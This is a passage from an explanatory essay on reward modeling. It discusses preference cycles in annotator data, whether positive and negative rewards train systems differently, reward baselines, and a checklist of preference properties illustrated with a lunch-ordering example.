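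Some developers treat cycles as mistakes instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that looks for cycles and near-ties in annotators' labels, corrects them or gives them less weight, and then fits a Bradley–Terry model. On subjective questions, the resulting labels agreed with human judgements 84% of the time, compared with 76% for labels from human annotators alone. Correcting cycles is sensible if they come from careless answers. But the paper also lists conflicts between groups of annotators as a cause, and correcting those cycles removes a real disagreement from the data. Before correcting cycles, the developer should check whether they persist when the same people judge the same pairs by the same criterion.

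### Whether positive and negative rewards train differently

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but some alignment researchers argue that it changes what a system learns on the way to that policy. Rewarding a system for drinking juice strengthens whatever in the network led it to the juice, and this tendency might carry over to other situations. Punishing it for everything else weakens other tendencies without strengthening that one. Two systems trained in these different ways could then behave the same in training and differently afterwards.

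The basic learning rule makes a sampled action more likely if its reward is positive and less likely if its reward is negative. Suppose the lunch program suggests eggplant, tuna and turkey equally often, and its learning rate is 1. A reward of +1 for eggplant raises eggplant's score inside the network by 0.67 and lowers the other two by 0.33 each. A reward of −1 for tuna lowers tuna's score by 0.67 and raises the other two by 0.33 each. The negative reward teaches the program to avoid tuna but doesn't show whether eggplant or turkey is better.

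A constant $c$ leaves the average adjustment unchanged, as in the earlier comparison of likes and aversions, because its effects on the possible actions $a$ cancel:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, c\, \nabla \ln \pi(a) = c\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = c\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Any difference must therefore arise because real training uses a limited number of samples, which makes the adjustments noisy. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) shows that subtracting a constant *baseline* from every reward can reduce this noise, and that the best baseline is close to the long-run average reward.

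Noise is only part of the explanation. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) studied a choice between actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The system initially chose the best action less than 1% of the time and the worst about 88% of the time. Following the average adjustment would have led it to the best action whatever the baseline. But with small baselines, some runs settled permanently on a worse action, which didn't happen with a larger baseline. This is probably because subtracting a large baseline from 0.7 gives a negative reward, so the system keeps trying other actions.

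*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) found a similar effect in systems that learn a value for each action. Subtracting a constant from every reward made them explore more, probably because untried actions then looked better than familiar ones. Adding a constant made them more cautious.

#### Tests on language models

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) comes close to a direct test. It reports training language models on mathematics problems by either rewarding only correct answers or punishing only wrong ones. If a model is correct with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p$ in the first case and $-(1-p) = p - 1$ in the second, so the two goals differ only by a constant.

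A model rewarded for correct answers quickly became more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but did worse than a model punished for wrong answers when given many tries. Combining the two methods, with less weight on correct answers, solved 76.6% of the problems in MATH, a standard set, on the first try. This equalled the best method tested, and the combination also did best at every number of tries up to 64.

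*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports the same pattern. Models trained only on correct answers became less varied and wrote shorter solutions than models trained only on wrong answers.

This is good evidence that the sign of a reward matters in practice. But it supports only part of the argument about juice, because the tests measured accuracy, variety and length on mathematics problems, not whether a system trained with positive rewards goes on to pursue similar things in unfamiliar settings.

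When a reward model is trained on comparisons, the constant added to its scores is arbitrary, so training an AI system on the raw scores could mostly reward or mostly punish it by accident. Subtracting a baseline avoids this. Munos and colleagues, for example, subtract one half from every win probability. But subtracting a baseline also removes any true zero point the scores had. If Ben rated every lunch below zero, subtracting his average rating would give the least bad lunch a positive reward.

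### A checklist for a trained system

Anyone who wants to rely on a trained system should ask which properties of people's preferences its developers measured and which they assumed.

| Property | How to measure it | What training often assumes instead | Uses that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers people prefer | Repeated comparisons, in both orders | One label per pair is right | All uses |
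| A single ranking | Compare all three pairs in sets of three | No cycles | Naming one best answer; repeated retraining |
| No effect from other options | Random sets of three or more | What holds for pairs holds for larger sets | Choosing from long lists |
| Strength of preference across prompts | Sums of money, or gambles | Consistent choices mean strong preferences | Trading a gain on one task for a loss on another |
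| Zero point | Choices that include taking nothing | Winners are good and losers bad, or zero means average | Declining to answer; blocking bad answers |
| Weight of bad results against good ones | Ask people to accept or refuse a mixture of both | The developer's chosen weights | Safety decisions |
| Whose preferences these are | Follow the same people across questions | Everyone shares one set of preferences | Serving individuals or minorities |

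A test for cycles needs a baseline because some cycles appear by chance. *TASTE* (2026), which describes a dataset of designers' judgements of computer-generated graphics, recommends testing for cycles before any training. If people share one ranking and make occasional mistakes, their majority preferences should contain fewer cycles than random answers would. Groups with opposed tastes should produce more. The rate expected by chance depends on the study's design, so researchers have to calculate it each time. For example, if three people each rank three options at random, the majority preferences form a cycle 5.6% of the time.

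The list also needs checking whenever someone puts an existing system to a new use. A program trained with DPO on Ben's choices between lunches may be good at picking the one he dislikes least. If the caterer later lets it skip an order when nothing suits him, it will also need a zero point, the value Ben places on having no lunch, which nobody measured.
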